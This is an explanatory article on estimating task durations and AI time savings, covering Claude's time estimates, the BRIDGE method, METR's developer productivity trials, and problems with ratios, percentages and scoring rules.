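Estimates shrunk by the ideal amount would distort a 50% time horizon only slightly. Tasks estimated at four hours would typically take four hours, so the success-rate curve would still cross 50% in about the right place. But tasks with the same estimate would vary in difficulty, which would flatten the curve and make the 80% horizon too short. Before using Claude's estimates this way, an evaluator would need to check that tasks with a given estimate typically take that long.

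Claude's time estimates were fairly stable when Anthropic reworded the question, with log correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between versions. Similarly, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that replacing "a skilled human professional" with "a human expert" changed two models' estimates by only about 3%. Estimates this consistent can still all be too high or too low by the same factor.

Anthropic's main result also required an estimate of the time the user spent working with Claude. The saving is 1 minus the time with AI divided by the time without it, and the median saving was 84%. The test on software tasks checked only estimates of the time without AI. If those estimates were twice the true times for the conversations, a reported saving of 84% would be a true saving of 68%. If they were 61% of the median, as in the MMRE example, a true saving of 84% would be reported as 74%. Anthropic also acknowledges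 that Claude can't see the work people do after a conversation ends, such as checking Claude's answers.

In February, METR (2026) applied the same idea to work with coding agents, but reported the estimated time without AI divided by the estimated time with it. If both estimates are too high by the same factor, the errors cancel in the ratio, but an error in only one of them carries over in full.

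The Decoder describes a later Anthropic report that used a measure much like a time horizon, the estimated human work time at which Claude's success rate fell to 50%. This was 3.5 hours for requests through its programming interface and about 19 hours in its chat app, where users can correct it along the way. For the programming interface, success fell only from about 60% on tasks under an hour to about 45% on tasks over five hours. Because success fell so slowly with task length, a small error in the success rates could move the 50% point by hours.

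### Inferring human time from success

*BRIDGE* instead infers how long a task takes humans from which models succeed at it. It first gives each task a difficulty score based on those successes, then uses METR's tasks to convert the scores into time. On those tasks, difficulty explained 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time.

On a set of hacking challenges, 92% of BRIDGE's estimates were within a factor of two of the recorded human time. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which estimated the time from descriptions of the tasks, ranked the challenges reasonably well but consistently overestimated the time. Part of the overestimate may arise because the models had to estimate an expert's time, while the recorded time is that of the first team to succeed, which is likely to be unusually fast.

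The comparison leaves out challenges that no model solved, so it doesn't show how well BRIDGE works on the hardest ones. Using its estimates to measure AI progress is also somewhat circular. If a task's duration is estimated from how often models fail at it, these estimates aren't independent evidence that models fail more often on tasks that take people longer.

### Developers' forecasts of time saved

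People also have trouble estimating how much time AI saves them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's randomised trial with 16 developers and 246 tasks from projects they knew well. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI tools. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use the tools. Afterwards, they estimated how much AI had changed their times.

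The table shows the predicted and measured changes. The time ratio is the time with AI divided by the time without it, and the last column is the measured ratio divided by the predicted one.

| Source | Change in time | Time ratio | ln(time ratio) | Too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, before | −24% | 0.76 | −0.27 | 1.57 |
| Developers, afterwards | −20% | 0.80 | −0.22 | 1.49 |
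| Machine-learning experts | −38% | 0.62 | −0.48 | 1.92 |
| Economists | −39% | 0.61 | −0.49 | 1.95 |
| Measured | +19% | 1.19 | +0.17 | |

The developers expected AI to save them time and afterward believed it had, but it slowed them down. The 95% confidence interval for the measured change in task time runs from +2% to +39%, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. The study used AI tools from early 2025, and its result doesn't apply to current ones.

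The same developers were reasonably good at telling long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. On average, they forecast about 112 minutes without AI and 85 with it. If the forecast without AI had been exactly right, a 19% slowdown would have meant 133 minutes with AI, so the 85-minute forecast would have been 36% too low. That isn't a large error for a software estimate, but it is enough to make a slowdown look like a saving.

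An evaluator should therefore score the predicted change separately from the two durations. Log-ratio error works well if x and y are the predicted and actual time ratios:

ln(0.76 / 1.19) = −0.45

Relative error works badly when applied to the percentage changes themselves. The forecast of −24% is 43 percentage points from the measured +19%, a relative error of 226%. If the measured change had been +1%, the same forecast would have been closer, but its relative error would have risen to 2,500%. Its log-ratio error would have shrunk to −0.28.

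This score works only for groups of tasks. Each developer did each task once, either with AI or without it, so nobody knows how long a particular task would have taken the other way.

### Why "24% faster" is ambiguous

"24% faster" could mean that a task takes 24% less time or that the developer works at a 24% higher speed. A 60-minute task would take about 46 minutes in the first case and 48 in the second. The difference is much larger for bigger effects. Taking 80% less time means working five times as fast, while an 80% higher speed reduces the time by only 44%.

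Becker and colleagues note that "speedup" properly refers to a rate, although they use it for a change in time. METR's later update uses "a speedup of -18%" to mean that tasks took 18% less time, although taken literally the phrase would describe a slowdown. Giving the two durations, or their ratio, removes the ambiguity. On the log scale, switching from time to speed changes only the sign. For example, ln 0.76 is −0.27 and ln(1 / 0.76) is +0.27.

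Whether experts predict a ratio or its inverse can also affect a forecast. Becker and colleagues inverted the experts' predicted ratios to get the changes in time, and warn that experts asked for the inverse might not have given equivalent answers. Suppose an expert thinks AI is equally likely to double a developer's speed or leave it unchanged. The mean speed ratio is 1.5, which would imply 33% less time. The mean time ratio, however, is 0.75, or 25% less time. The geometric mean gives 29% less time for both ratios.

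The experts' payment creates another problem. Most could earn $50 minus $50 times the squared error of their ratio, but never less than zero. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that this floor makes the scoring rule improper. For example, an expert who gives a 90% chance to a ratio of 1 and a 10% chance to a ratio of 4 has a mean of 1.3. Without the floor, answering 1.3 would earn the most on average, but with it answering 1 does, because both answers pay nothing if the ratio is 4.

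Becker and colleagues also used logarithms to measure the effect itself:

ln(actual time) = α + β · (1 if AI was allowed, otherwise 0) + δ · ln(forecast time without AI) + error

The time ratio is e^β, where β is now the effect of AI rather than the slope of METR's curve. The forecasts adjust for differences in difficulty between the two groups of tasks. Without this adjustment, tasks with AI took 34% longer instead of 19%, partly because the developers had expected those tasks to take slightly longer anyway. The forecasts don't have to be unbiased for this, because if they were all too low by the same factor, only α would change.

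Treating e^β as the ratio of mean times assumes that AI doesn't change how much the times vary. If AI left the median unchanged but raised the log-sd from 0.7 to 0.9, β would be zero but the mean time would be 17% higher. That difference would matter to a company that wants to know its total hours.

### Later measurements

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten returning developers (95% interval −38% to +9%) and 4% less for 47 new ones (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true savings are probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The recorded times were also unreliable for developers who worked on something else while an agent ran. METR is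 therefore changing the study's design.

The later data suggest that developers can partly predict where AI helps. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% across all tasks and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This evidence is weak because the trial had trouble measuring the overall effect.

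People still report much larger gains than the trial measured. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, which would mean 67% less time. Respondents reported a smaller change in the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. The survey and the trial covered different people and periods, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much people exaggerate. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of the change in value of any group, and METR thinks this may be because they had its earlier findings in mind.
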